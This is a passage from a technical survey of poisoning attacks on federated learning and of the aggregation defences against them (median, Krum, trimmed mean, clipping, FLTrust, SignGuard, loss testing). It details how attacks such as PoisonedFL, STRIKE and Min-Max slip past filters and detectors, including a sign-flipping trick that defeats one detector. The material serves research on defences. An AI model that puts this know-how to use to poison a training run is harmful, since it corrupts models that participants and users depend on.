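Length still has a delayed effect through the running averages. *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) includes among its baselines a server with Adam that keeps 90% of the old m and 99% of the old v in each round. The paper runs this baseline only without attackers, but its response to a single bad round is easy to calculate. If the gradient is steadily 1 and the average is −1,000 in one round, plain descent immediately moves the parameter a thousand normal steps the wrong way. Adam moves it only about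 ten normal steps the wrong way over the following rounds, so the direct damage is small. But training then almost stops, because v now contains the square of 1,000 and decays by only 1% per round. Honest steps take about 800 rounds to regain half their normal length.

These limits apply only when Adam runs on the server. If participants run Adam locally, it normalises the updates that honest participants send, but a Byzantine participant can still multiply its own update by any number before sending it.

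### How well the formula predicts experiments

The earliest experiments used vectors so long that they hardly tested the threshold. Xie and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 20 workers, six of them Byzantine. Each Byzantine worker sent the negative sum of the honest gradients multiplied by 10²⁰. The sum contains 14 gradients, so c was about 1.4 × 10²¹, while the threshold for a 30% share is 2.3. Training with the plain average failed, as the formula predicts. A single step of this size would probably push the network's calculations past the largest number the computer can represent, and honest gradients could not then repair it. The same researchers repeated the attack in *Phocas* (2018). They wanted to find out which aggregation rules survive arbitrary vectors, and an extremely long vector is a reasonable choice for that purpose.

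The FedReason experiments used much shorter vectors. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues mainly studied a server on which a large language model chooses how to combine updates, but they also tested ordinary averaging. Ten participants trained a ten-class image classifier for 60 rounds, and three of them negated the change from their local training and tripled it. These three didn't take ascent steps locally, so the growth in the previous example does not apply, and c is 3. With averaging, the model reached 87.34% accuracy without the attack and 10.00% with it, the level of random guessing.

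The formula predicts this failure, since 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The server weighted participants by their number of examples, so the attackers had 29.1% of the weight on average instead of 30%, which changes the factor only to −0.16. Another server in the study tried three versions of the average in each round: the ordinary one, one with a step 1.5 times as long, and one with momentum. It kept the version that scored best on 500 clean images, but it also ended at 10.00%. Selecting among the versions offered little protection because all three are linear combinations of the same updates.

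However, the attackers' updates in this experiment were far from exact opposites of the honest ones. Participants held different mixtures of classes, so their updates would have differed even if everyone had been honest. In the first round of one run, the attackers' updates were about three times the typical length, but their cosine with the average of the seven honest updates was only about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular.

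These numbers allow a rough check if we treat the typical honest update as having length 1. If the seven honest updates don't oppose one another on balance, their average has a length of at least 1/√7, or 0.38. With 70% of the weight, they contribute at least 0.26 in their common direction. The attackers subtract 0.3 × 3 × 0.2, or 0.18. The combined update in that round therefore still pointed slightly in the honest updates' common direction, but it also had a sideways component of about 0.5 or more, mainly from the attackers.

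That sideways component probably caused much of the damage. It reversed what the model would have learned from the attackers' own images, which came from the same collection as everyone else's. A long step can also raise the loss in any direction, as the second-order term in the single-step inequality implies. The formula gives the right outcome here, but it is too simple because it treats seven participants' updates as pointing one way and the other three as pointing exactly the opposite way. The final accuracy doesn't identify the mechanism, because a classifier that gives the same answer for every image also scores exactly 10% on ten equally common classes.

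When the same three participants instead trained normally on wrong labels, the averaged model kept 78.93% accuracy. These updates differed from the reversed ones in both direction and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tripling. It does show that having 30% hostile participants is not enough by itself to reduce this model to guessing.

The formula fails in an experiment by Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*. One hundred participants trained a linear model with 50 parameters, and 40 of them replaced each descent step with an ascent step 1.1 times as long. This is below the threshold of 1.5 for a 40% share. The factor is 1 − 0.4 − 0.44, or 0.16, so training should have continued at about a sixth of its normal speed, but with plain averaging of all the parameters it diverged.

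One difference from the idealised case is that the server picked only ten participants at random in each round, so the attackers' share varied. The average reversed whenever five or more of the ten were attackers, which would happen in about 36% of rounds. The average factor over many rounds is still 0.16, because the other rounds move the model forward by more than the reversed rounds move it back. With the learning rate of 0.025 that Lari and colleagues used, the swings between rounds are too small to cause divergence by themselves.

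Each participant computed its gradient from a single example. A rough calculation with the reported settings suggests that the resulting noise cancels somewhat more than a third of the remaining progress, so the model would still converge, but slowly. The variance of the features also ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 between participants, and participants with larger features tend to produce longer gradients. The overall average would reverse if the attackers' average variance happened to be about 36% above that of the honest participants. Random allocation would rarely produce such an imbalance, although noise lowers the imbalance needed. Lari and colleagues reported averages over 100 trials, so even one diverging trial could make the reported error diverge.

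This combination is a possible explanation, but Lari and colleagues don't identify a cause. They also found that training remained stable against the same attackers when participants exchanged only 20% of the parameters in each round. They suggest that exchanging fewer parameters limits the immediate influence of a malicious update, but they don't claim a general guarantee. The formula doesn't account for the difference, because exchanging fewer parameters shrinks the honest and reversed contributions alike, so the sign of their sum stays the same. This model should have survived according to the threshold of 1.5, so the threshold isn't a safe security margin when participants differ and only a few take part in each round.

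## Small reversed steps against servers that filter updates

Aggregation rules that give extreme updates little or no influence stop the very long reversed gradients that defeat plain averaging. They are much weaker against malicious updates of ordinary length, because honest updates vary and a rule that allows for this variation must also let through malicious updates that fall within it.

### Four rules that resist extreme updates

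The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that participants send for each parameter. An extremely negative value counts as one value below the middle, just as a slightly negative one does, so the attacker gains nothing by making the update larger.

The trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately, dropping a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averaging the rest. If the server drops at least as many values at each end as there are attackers, it always drops the values from a very long reversed gradient.

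Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole vectors. Of n participants, at most m are assumed to be malicious. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours. It then applies only the update with the smallest total. A very long reversed gradient is far from every honest update, so its total is large and Krum does not select it.

Multi-Krum repeats this selection to pick several updates, then averages them. It rejects very long vectors for the same reason as Krum but makes better use of the honest updates. In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without attackers, the classifier reached 53.5% accuracy under Krum and 67.6% under Multi-Krum.

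For example, suppose five honest participants send the values 2, 3, 4, 4.5 and 6.5 for one parameter, with a mean of 4, and two malicious participants each send −4. The plain average of all seven values is 1.7, while the median, the trimmed mean that drops two values at each end, and Krum all give 3. If the malicious participants each send −4,000 instead, the average becomes about −1,140, but the other three results stay at 3.

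The median and the trimmed mean still fall from 4 to 3, because two extra values at the lower end shift the middle of the list. A malicious value therefore still influences both results, but its influence stops growing once the value lies outside the range of honest values.

Krum and Multi-Krum accept or reject each update as a whole, so the attacker faces a sharper trade-off. A longer reversed update does more harm if the server accepts it, but the server is more likely to reject it.

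### Shifts within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed how much damage malicious updates can do while staying within the normal range. Every malicious participant sends the same vector, whose value for each parameter is the mean of the honest values plus a small multiple, z, of their standard deviation. If everyone's data come from the same source, the attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates, because it can estimate their mean and spread well enough from the machines it controls.

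This vector shifts every parameter upward, whichever way honest training moves it, so it is not exactly a reversed update. It exaggerates the change to parameters that honest training increases, and it shrinks the change to those that honest training decreases, or reverses it if the spread is large enough. Late in training, honest changes are small compared with the differences between participants, so the attack can reverse the change to nearly half of the parameters.

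To control the median, the malicious value must have enough honest values beyond it. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, it needs two, and Baruch and colleagues calculate from the normal distribution that z can be as large as 1.75. That is somewhat optimistic, because on average only about one of the 26 honest values lies beyond that point. Their experiments had at most 12 attackers among 51 participants. For 12 attackers, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.6, but the experiments used shifts of 1 and 1.5, so the malicious value would rarely have been the median itself. However, the version of the trimmed mean they tested averages the 27 values nearest to the median, and these can still include values 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

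Baruch and colleagues first shifted every participant's update to see how sensitive the models were. With plain averaging, a shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on handwritten digits and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. Then, on CIFAR-10, they made 20% of the participants malicious and used a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean and 66% with Krum. These drops must be relative, since accuracy started at only 59.6%, and they correspond to final accuracies of about 43%, 33% and 20%.

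Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of the participants shift their values by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Krum applies the whole shift whenever it selects a malicious update. Even with 5% malicious participants, accuracy with Krum fell by 33%. Part of that loss may come from Krum itself, which produces a worse model than averaging even when every participant is honest. Averaging still does not protect against very large updates.

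### Turning the result against the true gradient

Theoretical guarantees for these rules often limit the distance between the server's result and the mean honest gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out in *Fall of Empires* that this limit doesn't ensure a positive inner product between the result and the true gradient, which is needed for a short step to lower the loss. As training converges, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the sampling error in each participant's gradient does not. The result can then be close to the true gradient and still point the opposite way.

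They give an example with one parameter. Three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious participants send −4 and −2. The five values in order are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1. The server subtracts the median, which moves the parameter uphill. The attackers have only changed which honest value is in the middle. If the honest values had been 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, the median would have been 0.05 and training would have continued, though more slowly.

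Whether the attack on the median succeeds therefore depends on how large the sampling error is compared with the gradient. With 25 participants, 12 of them attackers, the median is the smallest of the 13 honest values if all malicious values lie below them. Xie and colleagues prove that this median is negative on average if the true gradient is positive but less than about 0.29 standard deviations, whatever the distribution of the errors. For normally distributed errors, the smallest of 13 values lies about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the attack can reverse much larger gradients. With only five attackers, the median is the eighth smallest of 20 honest values, about 0.3 standard deviations below the mean. The attackers' share of participants therefore limits the shift, whatever the length of the malicious vector.

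In an experiment on CIFAR-10, 12 malicious participants out of 25 sent the mean honest gradient multiplied by a negative number. Training with the median failed whether that number was −0.1 or −10. When the malicious participants sent zeros, training stalled because, with 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. Under plain averaging, the same zeros would only have halved the speed.

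Krum can select a reversed vector if it is short. In another example from Xie and colleagues, six honest participants send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious participants each send −0.1. Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its four nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest total. A malicious value's nearest neighbours are the two other malicious values, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which gives a total of 0.0244. The lowest total for an honest value is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum selects −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22. If the attackers send −1 instead, their total rises above 2 and Krum selects the honest value 0.14.

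Models with many parameters make this easier, because sampling errors point in different directions and keep honest gradients apart. A short reversed vector lies near the centre of the honest ones and has exact copies of itself as neighbours. If the errors are perpendicular to one another and equal in length to the true gradient, a rough calculation suggests that Krum with 25 participants, 11 of them malicious, selects a reversed vector when its length is less than 2.3 times that of the true gradient. If the errors are three times as long as the gradient, the limit rises to about 9 times. This fits the experiment, which had the same numbers of participants and attackers. Krum failed against reversed vectors no longer than the honest mean but withstood vectors ten times as long.

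The results also explain why earlier tests were reassuring. Xie and colleagues note that Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum with very long opposite vectors, which it rejects easily. The original test of the median used mislabelled data, which probably produced malicious values on both sides of the honest ones. However, the attackers in *Fall of Empires* see every honest gradient and make up 44% or 48% of the participants, close to the largest share these rules can handle.

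### Searching for the longest step that passes

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr treated the trade-off as a search problem. Their attacker starts from the mean honest update, picks a fixed direction to push it in, and searches for the most damaging distance. Against Krum, this is the greatest distance at which the server still selects a malicious update. Against the median and the trimmed mean, it is the distance that moves the server's result farthest from the honest mean.

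The accuracy changes below were measured with 20% of participants malicious and an attacker who knew the rule and every honest update. The purchase task again has 100 classes.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 photographs | Purchase records | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% → 9.9% | 62.1% → 0.8% | 88.6% → 54.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% → 30.8% | 91.9% → 70.5% | 96.1% → 77.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% → 21.9% | 92.0% → 68.6% | 96.2% → 85.2% |
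| Median | 65.5% → 24.6% | 87.4% → 76.4% | 93.2% → 88.8% |

Krum lost the most accuracy on the purchase records and the digits, and it fell to random guessing on two of the three tasks. On CIFAR-10 and the purchase records, a 5% share of attackers was enough to cause this, even when the attacker saw only the honest updates computed on its own machines. The other rules combine many updates, so some honest influence remains in every round.

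Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared three directions. The first points exactly opposite to the mean honest update. The second keeps only the signs of that opposite vector, so it pushes every parameter equally hard. The third pushes each parameter downwards in proportion to how much honest participants disagree about it, which resembles the shift in *A Little Is Enough* with the opposite sign.

Pushing in the exact opposite direction did the most harm on the purchase records, but against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy by only 14.2 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for the sign vector and 36.8 for the push based on disagreement. The disagreement-based push probably did more damage because the parameters on which honest participants disagree most leave the most room for a malicious value.

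On handwritten digits with Krum, pushing directly opposite to the honest mean raised accuracy by 4.7 points, whereas the sign vector lowered it by 24.1. Krum normally applies one participant's noisy update. If the longest push that passes is too short to reverse the honest mean, the malicious vector is a shortened version of that mean, with less noise than any individual update, which may explain the improvement. In the same study, the small shift from *A Little Is Enough* raised Krum's accuracy on the purchase records by more than 15 points, so a malicious update that Krum accepts can still improve the model.

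They also tested attackers who don't know the server's rule. One attack, Min-Max, keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A stricter version, Min-Sum, limits the total squared distance to all honest updates, which usually means a shorter step. When the attacker also couldn't see the honest updates, the shorter step worked better against Krum, which rejects whole updates. Min-Sum lowered accuracy on the digits by 25.3 points, while Min-Max lowered it by only 0.7. The longer step worked better on CIFAR-10 against the trimmed mean, which limits each value separately. Min-Max lowered accuracy there by 38.7 points, compared with 27.9 for Min-Sum.

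All these attacks became weaker when the server used only 10 of the 50 participants in each round. The loss on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean dropped from 45.8 to 14.0 points. Some rounds then include few or no malicious participants, so honest participants can repair the damage.

### Pushing the same way in every round

An attack can do considerable harm in a single round and still leave an accurate model if its effects cancel over time. Yueqi Xie and colleagues, who developed an attack along one fixed random direction called PoisonedFL, measured this cancellation using the flipping rate. This is the fraction of parameters for which a malicious update has the opposite sign to the one in the previous round. Independent random signs would produce a rate of 50%.

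One experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier trained with the trimmed mean. The attack was an earlier method designed to push the server's result away from the honest one. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, the flipping rate was around 10% and the model made many errors. Over about the last 1,500 rounds, the rate was above 40%, and the final model was accurate. Another attack, which pulls the model towards a randomly chosen set of parameters, had a flipping rate above 35% throughout.

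Reversed gradients probably change sign so often because honest gradients do. Once the model is near a minimum, the sign of an honest gradient depends mostly on sampling error, so the sign of the reversed gradient does too. Suppose a malicious push moves a parameter by one unit in each of 1,000 rounds. If the push has a 40% chance of changing direction from one round to the next, the parameter typically ends only about 39 units from where it started. If the chance is 10%, it ends about 95 units away.

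PoisonedFL therefore gives up the gradient's direction so that it can push the model the same way in every round. The attackers adjust only the size of the push, making it resemble honest updates and shrinking it if the server seems to be rejecting it. They see the shared model in each round but no honest data or updates, and they don't know the server's filtering rule.

The main experiments used 1,200 honest participants and 240 malicious ones, so about 17% were malicious. The server picked a tenth of the honest and malicious participants in each round. The comparison includes seven earlier attacks, five of which gave the attacker access to all the honest updates. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the final model got wrong.

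| Task | Rule | No attack | Most damaging earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 6.8 | 75.3 |
| Handwritten digits | Median | 4.7 | 8.7 | 86.5 |
| Handwritten digits | Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
| Purchase records | Multi-Krum | 11.1 | 17.0 | 73.6 |
| Purchase records | Median | 16.7 | 50.2 | 70.5 |
| Purchase records | Trimmed mean | 8.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |

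On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL raised the error to 90% with all three rules, the same as random guessing. Across five datasets and nine ways of running the server, it made the model nearly useless in 29 of 45 cases. The exception is the last row of the table, where an attack that uses knowledge of the honest updates did more damage, so persistence doesn't always outweigh a well-chosen direction.

When the attackers on CIFAR-10 made their updates extremely long, PoisonedFL worked about as well as before against the median and the trimmed mean but much worse against Multi-Krum, which rejected the updates. With the adjusted length, about 32% of the malicious updates passed Multi-Krum on the purchase records, which was enough for the attack to work because the accepted updates all pushed the model in the same direction.

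One of the earlier attacks in the comparison sends extremely long random vectors that change from round to round. With the trimmed mean, it left the error on CIFAR-10 at 34.8%, almost the same as without an attack. Long vectors with a fixed direction raised the error to about 90%, so length cannot explain the difference. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because participants in the random attack also draw their vectors separately, and these vectors partly cancel within each round.

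Pushing in a constant direction is not enough either. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* shifts every parameter upward in every round, yet in these experiments it left the error on digits at 2.8% with the trimmed mean. Near a minimum of the loss, honest training pulls back harder the farther the model moves, so a constant push of fixed length moves the model only until the two balance, which is not far if the push is short. PoisonedFL sets the length of each push in proportion to the latest change in the shared model, so a successful push allows a longer one in the next round, which may be how it keeps the model from settling at that point.

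A server could also try to detect the attack by its persistence, because PoisonedFL's original updates never flip a sign, while honest ones often do. Xie and colleagues tested a detector based on this difference, and it accurately identified the malicious participants. But when the attackers randomly flipped slightly more than 8% of their signs and made those entries tiny, the detector failed and the model's accuracy still fell to the level of random guessing. An older detector, FLDetector, treats inconsistent updates as suspicious, so it classified every PoisonedFL participant as honest.

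### Room left by differing data

The attacks so far exploit random differences between honest updates. When participants hold different kinds of data, their gradients also differ systematically. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the honest gradients of 100 participants with unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. In the rounds they examined, many of the gradients formed a dense group some distance from the mean of all honest gradients, a pattern they call gradient skew.

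Skew is a problem because filtering rules tend to favor updates that lie close together. Suppose five honest participants send −1 for a parameter and five other honest participants, with different data, send 4. The honest mean is 1.5. If one malicious participant also sends −1, six of the eleven values are −1, so the median is −1. A server that uses the median then moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Because five honest participants sent the same value, no test of that value alone could identify it as malicious.

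STRIKE, an attack by Liu and colleagues, places malicious updates within the dense group of honest updates, on the side away from the honest mean. The server then tends to accept the group and treat the remaining honest updates as outliers. These outlying updates may contain what the model needs to learn about less common data, so rejecting them does harm in itself. The attacker must see the honest gradients to find the group.

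On handwritten characters divided by writer, accuracy with Multi-Krum was 22.1% under STRIKE and 62.1% under the most damaging of six other attacks. With DnC, a filter that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed to remove updates that stand out along the direction of greatest variation, the figures were 17.6% and 75.4%. STRIKE had little advantage against the median. On the characters, accuracy was 55.2% under STRIKE and 58.4% under the most damaging other attack, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 48.3% and 49.2%.

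The difference between STRIKE and the other attacks shrank as participants' data became more alike, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that STRIKE's effect could be limited when everyone's data come from the same source. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also found that their attacks did more damage when they divided the data less evenly. PoisonedFL depends less on differences between participants' data. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing even when honest participants had similar data.

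*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes the room that filtering leaves for an attacker as a region with a boundary. With a hard boundary, the server excludes every update outside the region. With a semi-soft boundary, it gives less weight to updates that look suspicious on features such as similarity to other updates, and with a soft boundary, the weight declines smoothly. The paper's attack places malicious updates near the edge of the region and keeps them in a similar direction from round to round. Each update is acceptable on its own, but together they gradually move the centre of the region, and the next round's boundary moves with it.

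The categories fit some rules better than others. Zhao and colleagues class the median as a hard boundary, although an extreme value still shifts the median, and plain averaging as a soft boundary, although it never gives unusual updates less weight. The idea of a moving boundary is still useful because it explains how an attack can persist while keeping its updates to an acceptable length. A server that checks each round separately has no fixed point from which to measure the drift.

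### Length, direction and persistence under each rule

When the server takes the median of the updates, malicious values need to be on the harmful side of the honest ones, but making them larger has no further effect once they are outside the honest range. Each round's shift is limited, so serious damage depends on the shifts adding up over many rounds. An attacker with close to half of the participants is an exception, because it can reverse the result in almost any round once the gradient is small.

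The version of the trimmed mean that drops the largest and smallest values behaves similarly. The version that keeps only values near the median is more sensitive to the length of the malicious update, because it may include a moderate malicious value in the average but never an extreme one. Direction also matters more than PoisonedFL's overall results suggest, as the results on purchase records show. If the attacker knows the honest updates, reversing them can do more damage than pushing persistently in a random direction.

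Length is decisive against Krum, because Krum discards an update that is too long and uses an accepted one in place of all the others. The direction of an accepted update then determines whether it harms or helps the model. Persistence probably matters less, since no honest update from the same round offsets a malicious one that Krum selects, but none of these studies tested Krum with direction fixed and persistence varied.

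An attack on Multi-Krum also needs updates of a suitable length, but Multi-Krum averages the malicious updates it accepts with honest ones, so a single success does less damage. Persistence therefore matters more than length. The earlier attacks raised the error on digits to at most 6.8%, even when the attacker could see every honest update, while PoisonedFL raised it to 75.3%, although most of its updates were probably rejected.

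## What bounds the damage: limits on length, tests of direction and the attacker's share

Aggregation rules such as the median and Krum compare updates with one another, so they let through harmful updates that resemble honest ones. A server can also cap the length of every update, compare its direction with a reference, or measure its effect on the loss. A reversed gradient can still do some harm under each of these protections, and the amount depends heavily on the share of participants the attacker controls.

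### Capping the length of every update

In norm clipping, the server chooses a maximum length C, shortens any longer update to C without changing its direction, and then averages the updates. If a share α of the participants is malicious, together they can add a vector of length at most αC to the average in each round. This limit is 0.001C for a share of 0.1% and 0.2C for a share of 20%.

The average points uphill only if the attackers' contribution outweighs the honest one. Suppose the honest updates have a mean of length h, and attackers with a share α of the updates send vectors of length C in the opposite direction. The average reverses if h is less than αC/(1 − α), which is about 0.1% of C for a 0.1% share and 25% of C for a 20% share. Near a minimum, each honest update may have length C while their mean is much shorter, so a 20% share may be enough.

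Clipping each update to length C limits the damage in each round but not the total. If attackers push in the same direction for 1,000 rounds, their contributions add up to at most C with a 0.1% share of the updates and 200C with a 20% share. But honest training pulls the parameter back. On the quadratic loss λθ²/2, a constant outward push from attackers with share α balances the honest gradient at θ = αC/((1 − α)λ). The table shows where the parameter settles when C is 1 and the attackers put their whole push into one direction.

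| Attacker share | Curvature λ | Distance from the minimum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 25 | 3.1 |

The final loss grows with the square of α/(1 − α), so the larger share raises it about 62,000 times as much as the smaller one. The final loss is also higher in flat directions, where honest training pulls the parameter back weakly, whereas ascent without a cap does most harm in steep directions. The parameter approaches its final value slowly, though. At a curvature of 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a 20% share, it takes about 870 rounds to cover half the distance.

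Shejwalkar and colleagues looked for this kind of slow damage by training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious. Their strongest attack lowered accuracy by less than 5% with clipping and had no effect with the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. With no attack, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants, clipping matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging, compared with 84.2% for the median and 46.9% for Krum. Clipping also takes little more computation than averaging, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates.

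If a server accepts only the sign of each entry and takes a majority vote for each parameter, an attacker gains nothing by lengthening its vector. *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (Park and Lee, 2024) also weights the votes. The server estimates how often each participant's signs disagree with the server's own decisions, and gives a participant with estimated error rate p a vote of weight ln((1 − p)/p).

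An honest participant with an error rate of 30% gets a weight of 0.85. If it reversed every sign, its error rate would be 70% and its weight −0.85, so the server would reverse its votes back and use them. Consistent sign flipping is therefore useless against this server once the weights are accurate. Reversing a random half of the signs would bring the weight to zero. Park and Lee's guarantee requires honest participants to outnumber malicious ones, and the attackers they consider flip signs with a fixed probability. An attacker that voted honestly until it had a high weight would be harder to handle.

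Discarding the length of updates can also hurt training when there is no attack. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, ordinary sign voting reached only 35.1% accuracy without an attack.

### Comparing directions

A reversed gradient of ordinary length passes any reasonable cap on length, so the server also needs some evidence of which direction reduces the loss. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence, FLTrust, in which the server gets this evidence by computing a gradient on a root dataset that it holds. The server weights each participant's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and its own gradient, and sets negative weights to zero. An exact reversal of the server's gradient has a cosine of −1, so it gets no weight.

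Every update that receives a positive weight points at least partly along the server's gradient, so the weighted average cannot point against it. Attackers can still push the model sideways. For example, an update at 45° to the server's gradient has a weight of 0.71 and moves the model as far sideways as forward.

How well this works depends on the root dataset. If only a few participants hold a kind of data that the root dataset lacks, their honest updates may receive little or no weight. An attacker could also damage performance on such data without moving against the server's gradient. Xiao and colleagues note that FLTrust has no convergence guarantee when participants' data differ. Their method, BR-DRAG, also uses a root dataset, but it turns deviating updates towards the reference direction and rescales them instead of discarding them. They prove that it converges under a looser limit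 than usual on the share of malicious participants. This is plausible because the root dataset gives the server information independent of the participants.

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents SignGuard, which needs no trusted data and is designed to catch attacks that stay close to the honest updates. The server finds the median length of all updates and discards any that are shorter than a tenth of the median or longer than three times the median. It then picks a random 10% of the parameters and counts how many of each update's entries for those parameters are positive, negative or zero. A clustering algorithm groups updates with similar proportions, and the server keeps the largest group. Finally, the server clips the updates that passed both tests to the median length and averages them.

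The proportions of positive and negative entries reveal the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, because shifting every parameter in the same direction changes the sign of many entries. But reversing a gradient only swaps the two proportions. If 60% of the honest entries are positive and 40% negative, the reversed update has 40% positive and 60% negative, so it stands out. The proportions barely change when the split is close to even.

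Xu and colleagues observed this with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 by 50 participants, ten of whom were malicious.

| Attack | Malicious updates that passed SignGuard | Accuracy with SignGuard | Accuracy with Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 0% | 92.9% | 42.6% |
| Sign flipping, unscaled | 39% | 88.6% | 92.4% |

SignGuard stopped the more elaborate attack completely but let through many gradients that were simply reversed. It also discarded 31% of the honest updates in the sign-flipping test. When the researchers added cosine similarity to a reference gradient to the clustering features, only 10% of the reversed updates passed and accuracy rose to 92.5%. The reference comes from the participants' own updates, such as the previous round's average. If attackers have already corrupted that average, the comparison becomes less reliable. Xu and colleagues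 say that similarity measures are unreliable against the most carefully designed attacks and leave finding a better measure as an open problem.

### Measuring the effect on the loss

The server can also test an update by applying it to a copy of the model and measuring the loss on held-out data before and after. An update fails the test if it raises the loss, either because its direction is reversed or because it is so long that it overshoots the minimum.

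Xu and colleagues cite two methods of this kind. Zeno scores each gradient by its estimated effect on the loss and uses the highest-scoring ones. A method by Fang and colleagues rejects updates that worsen the loss or the error rate. Gauntlet, a scoring system introduced in 2025, applies loss-based testing to language-model pretraining runs that anyone can join. The approach suits such runs because the operator cannot assume that most participants are honest, and general text for the held-out set is easier to obtain than a sample of people's private messages.

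The main drawback is the computation required. With 50 updates, the server must evaluate the loss 51 times per round, once for the current model and once for each altered copy. Using fewer held-out examples reduces the computation but makes the test less reliable. Suppose an update changes the loss by 0.001 on average and the change varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured change then has the correct sign only about 58% of the time with 100 examples, but about 98% of the time with 10,000. Short reversed steps are therefore hard to distinguish from honest ones, although each does little harm.

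The held-out data also determine what counts as harm. An honest participant with unusual data may raise the loss on the held-out set while improving the model for users with similar data. An attacker can lower that loss slightly while damaging abilities that the set does not cover.

Testing updates one at a time can also miss harm that appears only when they are averaged. If the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, the average of several updates that each lower the loss must lower it too. Neural networks lack this guarantee, so two updates may each lead to a good model while their average leads to a worse one. The server should therefore also test the combined update.

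All these checks require the server to see individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, protects participants' privacy but prevents the server from running the checks directly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use secure aggregation.

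### What a rule can guarantee without trusted data

Theoretical work usually measures an aggregation rule by how far its result can be from the honest mean, compared with how much the honest updates differ. Suppose m of n participants are malicious, and let S be a group of n − m updates with mean x̄. If F is the server's result, the rule is robust when some finite number κ satisfies

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the updates in S from x̄)

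for every possible set of updates and every choice of S. The inequality must hold for every choice because the server does not know which group is the honest one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call the smallest κ that works the robustness coefficient.

No rule can have a coefficient below m/(n − 2m). Suppose that eight of ten participants send 0, two send 1, and any two may be malicious. If the two that sent 1 are malicious, all the honest updates are 0, so the right side of the inequality is zero and the server must return exactly 0. The server can't distinguish this from the case where the malicious participants are two of those that sent 0, so it must return 0 there too. In that case the honest updates are six zeros and two ones, which have a mean of 0.25 and an average squared distance from the mean of 0.1875. The squared error of returning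 0 is 0.0625, a third of that distance, so the coefficient must be at least a third, which is m/(n − 2m) for n = 10 and m = 2.

If five participants send 0 and five send 1, either group could be the honest one. A robust rule would have to return both 0 and 1, so no rule is robust when half of the participants are malicious. Trusted data can give the server a reason to prefer one group.

Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. The table shows the results of their formulas for 100 participants, with Multi-Krum averaging n − m updates.

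| Attacker share | Lowest possible κ for any rule | Range for Krum's κ | Range for Multi-Krum's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.98–5.9 | 0.04–1.3 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 1.2–6.6 | 0.5–2.6 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 1.6–7.8 | 1.3–4.4 |
| 40% | 2 | 4.5–17.5 | 2–17.3 |

With one attacker among 100 participants, Krum's coefficient is close to 1 or higher, because the single update it applies keeps all of its individual error. Multi-Krum averages most of that error away, so it has a clear advantage when attackers are few. When attackers make up 40% of participants, the two methods' upper limits are almost the same. The formulas give only ranges for the true coefficients, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is better at every share of attackers.

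### The error floor and the value of momentum

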